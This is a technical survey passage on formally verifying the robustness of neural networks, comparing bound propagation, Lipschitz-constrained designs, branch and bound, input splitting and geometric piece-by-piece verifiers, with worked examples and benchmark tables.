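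Certified training adjusts a network's weights to make it easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are on the training examples. Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that the propagated bounds allow within a chosen radius, which favours weights that give the right answer and also keep the bounds tight. Some designers add only a small amount of this loss to another training method. For one of the two vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, the interval loss was multiplied by 0.01. The bounds may still be too loose at radii larger than the one used in training.

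### How far bound propagation has scaled

The strongest current verifiers are based on bound propagation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN took first place. It computes linear bounds on a GPU and splits the problem into parts when the first bound fails. The second-place tool, vibecheck, also uses bound propagation.

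The largest network in the competition's image benchmarks was VGG16, with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The time limits for its 18 test cases averaged 20 minutes. The two vision transformers had only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and each of their test cases had a limit of 100 seconds. Their pictures came from CIFAR-10, and each colour value could change by at most 1/255. The organisers of the vision transformer benchmark had already removed the pictures that a simple CROWN-like bound could easily verify, so the benchmark mostly tests what happens after a single pass fails.

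Memory often runs out before time does. CROWN has to store its coefficient matrices as well as the network's weights, and standard software keeps both on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two. Their largest test network had 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and more than a billion weights. At an L∞ radius of 0.01, CROWN used 26.8 GB on a single GPU and 13.5 GB on each of two. The test shows that the computation fits in memory, but not that the bounds are tight enough to prove anything about a network of that size. Because the network had only one hidden layer, the test also avoided the errors that build up with depth.

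In the same work, Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tested a more realistic network, a residual network for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with about 95 MB of weights. α-CROWN proved one property of it without splitting, using 4.6 GB. A second way of dividing the calculation among GPUs, which stores only part of the weights on each GPU and assembles each layer when the calculation reaches it, gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU. It reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks but saved no memory on the residual network, where the adjustable slopes took up more than 4 GB. They report memory use but no running times.

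Transformers remain much harder to verify. A vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters, or 0.3 MB of weights, needed 1 GB of memory on each GPU once the verifier began splitting. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier line of verification as limited to custom transformers with at most ten encoder blocks and far fewer than a million parameters. The paper's own method still gave meaningful bounds at 265,000 parameters and a radius of 0.01, but current language models have billions of parameters.

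Part of the difficulty is attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens (the pieces of text or image it processes). An attention head compares a query, computed from one token, with a key from each of the others. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted average. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of query and key makes the worst case hard to find. Finding it is NP-hard, even for two tokens, when the query can vary and the tokens lie in boxes, but takes polynomial time for boxes and ellipsoids when the query is fixed.

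Ataei also studies how quickly the error shrinks with the radius r. Interval bounds on attention have an error proportional to r. The output's true range is also proportional to r, so the bound overestimates by the same fraction however small the region is. Ataei's certificate, which treats the scores and the weighted average together, has an error proportional to r². On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, it was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each test covered only one head, though, and a proof about the whole model would have to combine the errors from all the heads.

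### A certified radius from the margin

The second approach replaces the bounds on individual neurons with one number for the whole network. Suppose the scores F(x) have a Lipschitz constant L, with distances between inputs and between lists of scores both measured in the same norm p. The margin has a slightly larger constant because it is a difference of two scores, and one can fall while the other rises. By Hölder's inequality,

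|(F_c − F_i)(x) − (F_c − F_i)(x′)| ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖x − x′‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

So the margin's constant is K = 2^(1/q) L, and the certified radius m/K becomes

m / (2^(1/q) L)

For Euclidean distance (p = 2) the factor is √2, and for the largest change in any coordinate (p = ∞) it is 2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, presents this formula as its central result. One evaluation certifies every radius below this limit, whereas bound propagation needs a new calculation for each radius.

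Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. The simple alternative from the previous section, multiplying the layers' constants, gives too high a value even for the original two-neuron network. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, x − 1), which stretches distances by √2. The second layer subtracts one value from the other and can stretch distances by another √2. The product is 2 instead of the true constant 1, so the certified radius at x = 0 falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

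A large margin also doesn't help if the constant is large. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, although its margin, by the formula above, was only about 0.34.

### How designers constrain the layers

Most designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. A linear layer stretches Euclidean distances by at most its largest singular value. If its matrix is orthogonal, the layer preserves all distances, and the product of the constants of many such layers is a tight bound.

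Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain these matrices. The earliest adds a penalty to the training loss that is zero only when WᵀW is the identity matrix. This pushes the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee that they reach it. The second computes W from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. For example, the exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training adjusts only the angle. Such formulas add computation to every training step. The third starts with orthogonal weights and changes the training step so that it moves along the surface of orthogonal matrices.

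*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the last of these to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Each training step multiplies the old matrix by the exponential of a small update. Because the update is small, two to four terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, the programme removes the remaining error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

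LipNeXt also has to replace convolutions, the small grids of weights that image networks slide across a picture. The paper proves that such a grid, applied to a single channel that wraps around at the edges, preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The grid can then only shift the picture and perhaps change its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and lets orthogonal matrices mix the results. For its non-linear step, it takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, instead of using ReLU, which would discard all negative values and with them part of the distance between inputs.

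Attention does not fit this scheme because its slope has no upper limit. Suppose an attention head has three tokens with values x, t and −t, uses x as the query, and has all its weight matrices set to 1. At x = 0 the head gives each token a weight of one third, and the slope of its output with respect to x is (2t² + 1)/3. This is 67 for t = 10 and grows without limit as t does. To limit the slope, designers can replace the product of query and key with a negative squared distance or rescale the scores, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

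Rounding errors can also invalidate these certificates. The power method, a standard way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches that value from below. If it stops early, the estimate of L is too low and the certified radius is too large. An error of 1% in each of 32 layers could overstate the radius by 37%. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on the reference code for GloRo, an earlier design. The code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also point out that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its constant depends on the accuracy of the whole calculation.

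### Certified accuracy today

A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins, which make its certified radii too small to be useful, so designers train for large margins. For Euclidean distance and a target radius ε, the loss penalises any training example whose margin is below √2·ε. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under any particular attack.

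Hu and colleagues report the highest overall results in their comparison with other networks of this kind. The radii below are Euclidean, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
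| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The CIFAR networks also trained on pictures from an image generator. Without those pictures, an older design called AOL has a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 than the better of two LipNeXt networks (49.0% against 45.9%), but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii. The network for radius 36/255, with two billion parameters, reached 57.0% ordinary and 41.2% certified accuracy. The network for radius 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. Each pass through the training data took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. At radius 1, certified accuracy is clearly higher than the previous result of 14.2%. At 36/255, it is half a percentage point higher than that of BRONet, a 2025 design with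 86 million parameters that also used artificial pictures.

These regions are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one of them to change by 36 levels, but if all of them change equally, each can change by only 0.65 of a level. To cover every change of up to one level per value, the certificate needs a radius of √3072/255, or about 55/255. To cover eight levels, it needs about 443/255, more than four times the largest radius in the table. In n dimensions, the Euclidean radius must be √n times the L∞ radius, so a good Euclidean certificate may be a weak one for L∞ boxes.

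### A solution or a different problem?

If a network's margin has a known Lipschitz constant K and is at least m at the reference input, one evaluation verifies every radius below m/K. This bound has the form required in the first section, with a constant g, so it appears to be better than sublinear. Whether it achieves the goal depends on whether the verifier has to accept the network it is given.

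The best argument for restricting the network is that doing so may exclude very little. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks with constrained weights and a sorting step in place of ReLU can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Murari and colleagues proved a similar result in 2025 for residual ReLU networks. A robust classifier has to change slowly near its inputs, so a design that can approximate every slowly changing function need not exclude the good classifiers. The certificate can even be exact. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the distance to the boundary between two classes, so one evaluation gives the true safe radius.

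Another argument for one-pass certificates is practical. Brau and colleagues rule out complete verification for real-time use on networks of interesting size because it is NP-complete, but a one-pass certificate can accompany every prediction. Engineers in other fields often choose designs they can check, and on this view there is no reason to treat a neural network differently.

But approximation theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and the ones cited here cover only functions with a single output. Training has not produced such weights for difficult datasets. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers passed 80% accuracy years ago, while LipNeXt reaches 57% with two billion parameters. A certificate for LipNeXt does not apply to transformers or to the networks already in use, most of which have no useful bound on K.

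Constant running time is not enough to make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and runs in constant time too. A fair comparison has to count how many safe regions each method proves safe. The Lipschitz certificate gives no answer for radii above m/K, as with the two-neuron network beyond a radius of 1.5. Certifying larger regions requires retraining for larger margins, which lowers accuracy even though the running time stays constant. On ImageNet, the network trained for radius 1 was 16 percentage points less accurate than the one trained for radius 36/255.

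*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice as a dilemma between restricting the class of models and accepting cases that no certificate covers. Restricting the models works for someone who controls the training and needs protection against small changes of a known size. It doesn't solve the original problem of verifying a given network with computation that grows slowly with the input region, because the method works only on networks prepared for it.

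That judgement would matter less if the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the evidence that it will is mixed. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made their network four times as wide and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Making it deeper than 32 layers hardly helped. More data also helps, but slowly. Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

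## Splitting the problem by neurons or by input boxes

On the two-neuron network, the best linear bound proves safety only for r below 2, although the network is safe at every radius. When a bound fails to prove safety, a complete verifier divides the problem into smaller parts, computes a new bound for each, and continues until it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample. It can divide by neurons, treating the on and off states of one neuron as separate cases, or it can cut the input region into smaller boxes. The running time depends mainly on the number of parts, which can grow with the radius.

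### Reluplex and mixed-integer encodings

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming (optimising a linear function under linear constraints). It first ignores the ReLU function and finds values for all variables that satisfy the linear constraints. Some neurons will then have an output that differs from max(0, z), where z is the neuron's input. Reluplex corrects either the input or the output of one such neuron, repairs any linear constraints that the correction broke, and repeats. If the same neuron needs correcting too often, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off.

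Postponing the splits this way avoids most of them. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons, which would have been impossible if the program had needed to check all 2^300 on/off patterns.

Other researchers passed the problem to general-purpose solvers for mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when some a, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

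y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The encoding needs one variable a for each unstable neuron and none for stable neurons. The number of unstable neurons depends on the region.

A mixed-integer solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The constraints then allow y to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line that CROWN uses. If the resulting bound is too loose, the solver picks a variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and solves both. Modern verifiers keep this procedure, called branch and bound, but replace the linear program with bound propagation, which runs much faster on a GPU.

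### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes branch and bound with adjustable linear bounds as the most effective approach at present. Shi and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN carries it out:

1. Compute a linear bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, stop, because the region is safe.
2. Otherwise, put the problem into a pool of open subproblems.
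3. Take a subproblem from the pool, choose an unstable neuron, and split it into two cases.
4. Compute a new bound for each case. Discard the cases with a positive bound and return the others to the pool.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the pool is empty, which proves the region safe, or until time runs out.

The program processes many subproblems at once, in batches sized to fit the GPU's memory. A practical verifier also searches for a failure, since finding one immediately disproves the property.

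For example, in the two-neuron network at r = 10, the input of the ReLU(x − 1) neuron ranges from −11 to 9, so the common rule from the previous section gives its lower line a slope of 0. The initial bound is 1.5 − 10 = −8.5, so the proof fails. The verifier then splits the ReLU(x) neuron at x = 0.

If this neuron is off, the margin is 1.5 + ReLU(x − 1), which is at least 1.5, so this case is safe. If it is on, the bound is 1.5 − x, which still falls to −8.5 at x = 10. The verifier therefore splits the ReLU(x − 1) neuron as well. When both neurons are on, the margin is 1.5 − x + (x − 1) = 0.5, so this case is also safe.

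In the remaining case ReLU(x) is on and ReLU(x − 1) is off, so the margin is 1.5 − x. This is at least 0.5 because x cannot exceed 1, but bound propagation over the original box would still allow x = 10. The verifier has to add the condition x ≤ 1 to the bound, which it does with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

w(x) ≥ 1.5 − x + β(x − 1)

The added term is never positive when x ≤ 1, so the inequality holds throughout this case. With β = 1 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5. The β in the program's name refers to these multipliers, and the α to the adjustable slopes of the lower lines.

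The proof uses three final cases and five bounds. The fourth on/off pattern is impossible because it would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 at once. No step depends on r, so the same three cases are enough for any radius above 1. With a slope of 1, the case in which ReLU(x) is on immediately has a bound of 1.5 − x + (x − 1) = 0.5, so the proof needs only two final cases.

The order of the splits matters too. If the verifier splits ReLU(x − 1) first, both cases have a bound of −4 at r = 10, even with the best multipliers, and both need a second split. The proof then needs seven bounds and ends with four cases, one of which contains no inputs. In a deep network, the extra work from a poor early split is repeated in every subproblem below it. Testing each possible split properly would take too long, so Shi and colleagues estimate the improvement from linear bounds that the verifier has already computed.

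Their main contribution is to extend the method beyond ReLU. Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero makes it linear on both sides, but a sine or sigmoid remains curved wherever the verifier splits it. Shi and colleagues therefore calculate good splitting points in advance and store them in a table. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, the method raised the share of test cases proved safe from 4% to 60%. But the verifier may have to split the same curved neuron many times, so the limit of two cases per neuron no longer applies.

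### How the radius affects the number of cases

The radius affects the number of branch-and-bound subproblems indirectly, by determining which neurons are unstable. As the previous section showed, a neuron becomes unstable when the variation in its input, ar, exceeds the size of that input at the centre, |c|. For a neuron in the first layer and an L∞ box, a is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights, so the neuron is unstable at every radius greater than |c|/a.

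*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The first neuron is stable because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The second is unstable because x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The paper's approximation gives an upper limit of 3 for the output, while the true maximum is 2. Splitting the unstable neuron removes this error, since the output is 2x₁ when the neuron is on and x₁ + x₂ when it is off, and neither can exceed 2.

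No split is necessary in a small box centred on (0.6, 0.4). The value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.2 at the centre and differs from that by at most 2r elsewhere in the box, so the neuron becomes unstable only when r exceeds 0.1.

Neurons in later layers have no such simple formula. A verifier has only computed bounds on their inputs, which loosen as r grows, so it may count a neuron as unstable even if it never switches within the region. Tighter bounds reduce the number of neurons that need splitting. Splitting one neuron can also help with later ones, because fixing its state may narrow their possible inputs.

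With k unstable ReLU neurons there are at most 2^k cases. Suppose a network has 300 neurons whose threshold radii are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The maximum number of cases is then:

| Radius r | Unstable neurons k | Maximum number of cases 2^k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 0.1 | 30 | about 1.1 × 10^9 |
| 0.2 | 60 | about 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 1 | 300 | about 2 × 10^90 |
| 10 | 300 | about 2 × 10^90 |

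Doubling the radius squares the maximum number of cases until every neuron is unstable, after which the maximum stays constant. This maximum grows exponentially with the radius throughout the range that a verifier might be able to handle. By the time it levels off, it is far too large for any computer to check every case.

For a network with 784 inputs, doubling r from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the maximum number of cases by about 10^9 and the volume of the input region by about 10^236. The number of cases from splitting neurons therefore grows sublinearly with volume here, even though it grows exponentially with the radius.

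The maximum is often a large overestimate, because branch and bound can discard a case before splitting every neuron. As a rough model, suppose each of the k unstable neurons lowers the bound by the same error e, each split removes one neuron's error, and the true minimum margin is m. The verifier can discard a case once the remaining errors add up to less than m, so it must split slightly more than k − m/e neurons.

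With k = 20, e = 0.1 and m = 1, the verifier needs 11 splits along each path and 2^11 = 2,048 final cases, compared with a maximum of about a million. If doubling the radius doubles k and e and lowers m to 0.8, it needs 37 splits along each path and about 1.4 × 10^11 final cases. All three changes add to the work, since a larger radius makes more neurons unstable, increases each one's error and usually leaves a smaller margin to absorb the errors. Real neurons contribute unequal errors, and a good choice of splits removes the largest errors first.

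### Cutting the region into boxes

A verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes instead of splitting neurons. Each smaller box has tighter bounds, and a box that lies inside one linear piece of the network has no unstable neurons. The number of boxes needed depends on which bounds the verifier uses.

On the flat part of the two-neuron network, beyond x = 1, interval bounds perform badly. For a box from p to q with p ≥ 1, they give

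w(x) ≥ 1.5 − q + (p − 1) = 0.5 − (q − p)

This is positive only if the box is narrower than 0.5. The stretch from 1 to 10 therefore needs 19 boxes, because 18 would each have to be exactly 0.5 wide, and the stretch from 1 to 100 needs 199. The rest of the region needs no more boxes, because the first box can extend to −r. Most programs cut boxes in half instead of choosing the best positions, so they need somewhat more boxes.

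| Radius r | Cases when splitting neurons | Boxes with the best cuts | Boxes when halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 19 | 30 |
| 100 | 3 | 199 | 256 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,999 | 2,048 |

The number of boxes grows in proportion to the radius and exceeds the number of evaluations in the search with a Lipschitz constant, which needed 13 at r = 10 and 133 at r = 100. Knowing the weights gives no advantage here, because interval bounds don't account for how the two neurons' slopes cancel.

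Linear bounds account for this cancellation, so a single cut at x = 0 is enough at every radius. On the left half, both neurons are off and the margin is exactly 1.5. On the right half, ReLU(x) is on, and using a lower line with slope 1 for ReLU(x − 1) gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin. The linear growth in the table therefore comes from combining input splitting with interval bounds, not from input splitting alone.

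If a method needs boxes below a fixed width everywhere, the number of boxes grows in proportion to the input region's volume. Better bounds may allow large boxes in some places, but each cut achieves less as the number of inputs increases. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has equal weights on all 784 pixels of a picture. Splitting one pixel's range in half creates two boxes, and the neuron's range in each is only about 0.06% narrower, because one pixel contributes 1/784 of the range and the cut removes half of that. Halving the neuron's whole range requires a cut in every pixel, which produces 2^784 boxes, compared with 32 for a neuron with five inputs.

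Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, and neuron splitting suits image classifiers. α,β-CROWN offers both.

### What the competitions measure

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows how large a network these methods can handle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, and all tools ran on hardware of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers again ran every tool themselves on rented cloud machines.

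The 2026 image benchmarks ranged from small vision transformers to VGG16. Their networks and time limits differed as well as their radii, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the effect of the radius. The share of cases solved also depends on how the organisers select the cases. For the transformers, they left out the easiest pictures, which would partly explain a low share.

Tools that check the actual program code, including its rounding errors, are much less capable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 problems, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and an incorrect one on 3%.

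Measuring how running time grows with the radius requires changing the radius while keeping the network and inputs fixed. Three studies from 2026 do this, each for a different kind of verification problem.

### Small perturbations over the whole input space

Athavale and colleagues verify global robustness, which covers every possible input rather than only those near one picture. They check whether two inputs can receive different answers when they differ by at most a radius ε in each coordinate. The stricter version forbids this if at least one answer is confident, and the weaker version forbids it only if both are.

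Their tool, TwoSafe, represents a set of inputs as a zonotope, which is a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. It passes two copies of the input set through the network together with a third zonotope that bounds their difference. Each unstable neuron adds a direction to account for the approximation error, so even a single pass takes somewhat longer when more neurons are unstable. If the bound fails, TwoSafe uses a form of input splitting, halving one of the original directions and checking both parts.

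The largest test network has 500 ReLU neurons and recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor readings. Each run had a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory.

| Confidence threshold | One confident answer, ε = 0.001 | One confident answer, ε = 0.01 | Both confident, ε = 0.001 | Both confident, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.40 s | out of memory | 11.05 s | 11.32 s (unsafe) |
| 0.7 | 1.39 s | out of memory | 12.44 s | over 2 hours |
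| 0.8 | 1.43 s | over 2 hours | 10.48 s | over 2 hours |
| 0.9 | 1.40 s | over 2 hours | 9.85 s | 10.75 s |
| 0.99 | 2.36 s | 2.50 s | 6.25 s | 7.24 s |

At ε = 0.001, TwoSafe proved all ten properties within 13 seconds each. At ε = 0.01, six runs exceeded the time or memory limit, and the other four finished within 12 seconds, three with proofs and one with a counterexample. Those three proofs took at most 16% longer than at ε = 0.001. This pattern fits initial bounds that either succeed after little or no splitting or leave a very large number of parts to check.

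These results do not determine how the time grows with ε. With a threshold of 0.9 and one confident answer, a tenfold increase in ε raised the time from 1.40 seconds to more than 7,200, a factor of at least 5,100. If the time follows a power of ε, the exponent is at least 3.7, but an exponential curve fits the two points equally well. If the longer run had finished after exactly two hours, the power law would predict about 550 seconds at ε = 0.005 and the exponential about 60, so one more measurement there could have distinguished them.

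Whether the time needed grows more slowly than the volume of the perturbation box also remains open. The volume increases by a factor of 10^561, so a 5,100-fold increase in time would be far below linear. But a run that times out gives only a lower limit on the time needed, so the true factor could be much higher.

Athavale and colleagues increased ε a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, on a network with four inputs and seven hidden neurons. The time for the stricter property rose only from 1.34 to 1.45 seconds. The network has at most 128 on/off patterns, so this test could not have revealed exponential growth.

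Neuron counts also predict these times poorly. A particle-physics network with 80 ReLU neurons and 16 inputs timed out at ε = 0.001 with a threshold of 0.6, while the network with 500 neurons took 1.40 seconds. The larger network may have been faster to verify because its training penalised the sum of its absolute weights. With smaller weights, a change in the input has less effect on each neuron.

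### Average times that rise and then fall

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) tested four radii on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Their method first tries a fast linear bound and, if that fails, semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimisation with tighter bounds. Neither verifier is complete, and neither splits the problem into cases where a neuron is on or off. The semidefinite verifier checks the nine wrong classes one at a time, which takes about 35 minutes per class, and stops at the first class it cannot exclude.

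| L∞ radius | Minutes per picture, semidefinite verifier alone | Share proved by the linear bound | Minutes per picture, both in sequence | Share proved by either | Share broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 329 | 42% | 191 | 88% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 318 | 14% | 274 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 296 | 14% | 254 | 68% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 156 | 14% | 134 | 36% | 58% |

The combined method takes longest at a radius of 0.15. Maleki and Adibi explain that at middle radii many pictures are borderline, so the fast bound fails and the slow verifier has to run. At 0.25 many pictures are clearly not robust, and the verifier rejects them after checking only a few classes. The average of 156 minutes corresponds to checking four or five classes instead of nine.

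Each combined time equals the semidefinite verifier's average time multiplied by the share of pictures that the linear bound failed to prove. At radius 0.1, for example, 328.98 × 0.58 = 190.8. The same calculation reproduces the other three values, so the combined times are probably estimates rather than separate timings. The calculation assumes that the pictures left for the semidefinite verifier take the average time, but they may be harder than average.

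The semidefinite problem also has the same number of variables and constraints at every radius, since r changes only the numbers in them. The falling times therefore show how soon the verifier stops without a proof, but little about how the difficulty of a proof depends on the region. Averages would pose a similar problem for a branch-and-bound verifier, because it too can stop as soon as it finds a failure. If more pictures become unsafe as the radius grows, the average time can fall while the time needed to prove the remaining pictures safe keeps rising.

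### Searches made up of many short queries

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses α,β-CROWN itself, so its reported times do reflect branch and bound. The paper studies circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons or filters that reproduce the behaviour of the whole network. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time. A component stays out only if the verifier can prove that, for every input in the region, the circuit's score for the correct class stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's score.

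The researchers ran about 100 searches at each radius, each covering the neighbourhoods of three inputs. Average times for a whole search were:

| Network | L∞ radius | Time per search | Components in the final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 677 s | 14.5 |
| MNIST | 0.009 | 664 s | 15.8 |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 612 s | 15.8 |
| MNIST | 0.050 | 1,700 s | 28.8 |
| TaxiNet | 0.001 | 202 s | 6.1 |
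| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 180 s | 6.8 |
| TaxiNet | 0.010 | 271 s | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 2,104 s | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 2,226 s | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2,971 s | 19.2 |

Increasing the radius tenfold multiplied the time by 2.5 on MNIST and by 1.3 on TaxiNet. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than doubling the radius multiplied the time by 1.4. In all three cases the time grew by a smaller factor than the radius, so at first sight the growth looks sublinear even in the strictest sense.

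But each query could use at most 45 seconds of branch and bound. A query that needs 46 seconds adds as much to the total as one that needs a year, so the time needed per query could grow exponentially without showing up in these averages. The queries also differ between radii, because any component the verifier fails to prove unnecessary stays in the circuit and changes every later query. On MNIST, the circuits at radius 0.05 have almost twice as many components as those at 0.005 because many more attempted removals failed.

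The small differences are not reliable either. On MNIST, the average time fell slightly between radii 0.005 and 0.010, but the standard deviations at these radii were between 97 and 184 seconds. In another MNIST experiment with seven radii, the searches behaved similarly at the smaller radii, while those from 0.03 to 0.05 took clearly longer and varied more. Having few unstable neurons at small radii and many at larger ones could explain this pattern, but the researchers did not count unstable neurons, so the experiment cannot confirm it.

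## Counting the linear pieces inside a region

Splitting neurons can create cases that contain no inputs, such as the fourth on/off pattern of the two-neuron network. Geometric verifiers avoid most of these cases by starting in the linear piece that contains the reference input and moving outwards from each piece to its neighbours. Their running time depends mainly on how many pieces they visit.

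### Visiting pieces in order of distance

Neighbouring pieces share a flat face, and crossing it normally switches exactly one neuron on or off. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, use these faces to find the exact distance from an input to the nearest class boundary. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps the faces in a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the nearest entry:

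1. Find the piece that contains the reference input, compute the distance from the input to each of its faces, and put the faces in the queue.
2. Take the nearest face from the queue. If it is part of a class boundary, stop, because its distance is the exact safe radius.
3. Otherwise, move to the piece on the other side, add its faces to the queue, and return to step 2.

A straight line from the reference input to an unvisited piece must first cross a face that is already in the queue, so the distances taken from the queue never decrease. This makes the latest distance a certified radius, so a user who stops the search early still has a valid proof for a smaller region.

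GeoCert computes each distance with a linear program for L∞ boxes or a quadratic program for Euclidean balls. A piece can have a face for every neuron, and the search has to visit every piece that is closer to the starting point than the nearest class boundary. Starting from x = 0 in the two-neuron network, the search visits all three pieces and then runs out of faces. This proves the network safe at every radius, with the same work for r = 10 and r = 1,000.

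Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. For the network with 70 hidden neurons, the average safe L∞ radius over 128 pictures was 0.191, and finding it took 1.3 seconds. For the network with 40 neurons, the average radius was 0.187 and the time was 4.0 seconds. A one-pass Lipschitz bound certified radii of only 0.136 and 0.132, but took about a hundredth of a second. A mixed-integer solver found the same exact radii as GeoCert in less than a second.

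GeoCert's advantage is that it produces useful radii before it finishes. On a network with 60 neurons and a five-minute limit, it certified Euclidean radii between 1.36 and 2.50 for five pictures, while the mixed-integer solver certified radii of 1 or 2. But the solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have certified anything in between.

### Using the layers to solve fewer problems

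GeoCert does not take into account how layers create pieces. The first layer's neurons divide the input space along planes, and the second layer's neurons divide each resulting part along further planes, so the final pieces lie inside larger first-layer parts. If a first-layer part contains 50 final pieces, GeoCert may recompute distances to the same first-layer planes for each of them.

LayerCert, the algorithm in *Hierarchical verification for adversarial robustness*, computes these distances once for the whole part. The problems it solves for early layers are also smaller because they leave out constraints from later layers. The paper proves that each problem the basic version solves corresponds to a different GeoCert problem that includes all of its constraints. Both algorithms visit the same final pieces in the same order, so basic LayerCert reduces the work for each piece but not the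 number of pieces.

The full version can also skip pieces. It computes interval bounds on the margin over a first-layer part, and if the lower bound is positive, it discards the part and all the pieces inside it. It also uses one CROWN bound at the start to rule out a whole side of the input space.

The tests covered 12 networks that distinguish 1s from 7s, with 100 pictures per network. Each search ended when it reached the nearest class boundary or an L∞ radius of 0.3, or after 30 minutes. The table gives the average number of linear programs and the average time for five of the networks.

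| Layers × neurons per layer | Total neurons | GeoCert | Basic LayerCert | LayerCert with both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 60 | 3,298 (212 s) | 1,618 (63 s) | 613 (23 s) |
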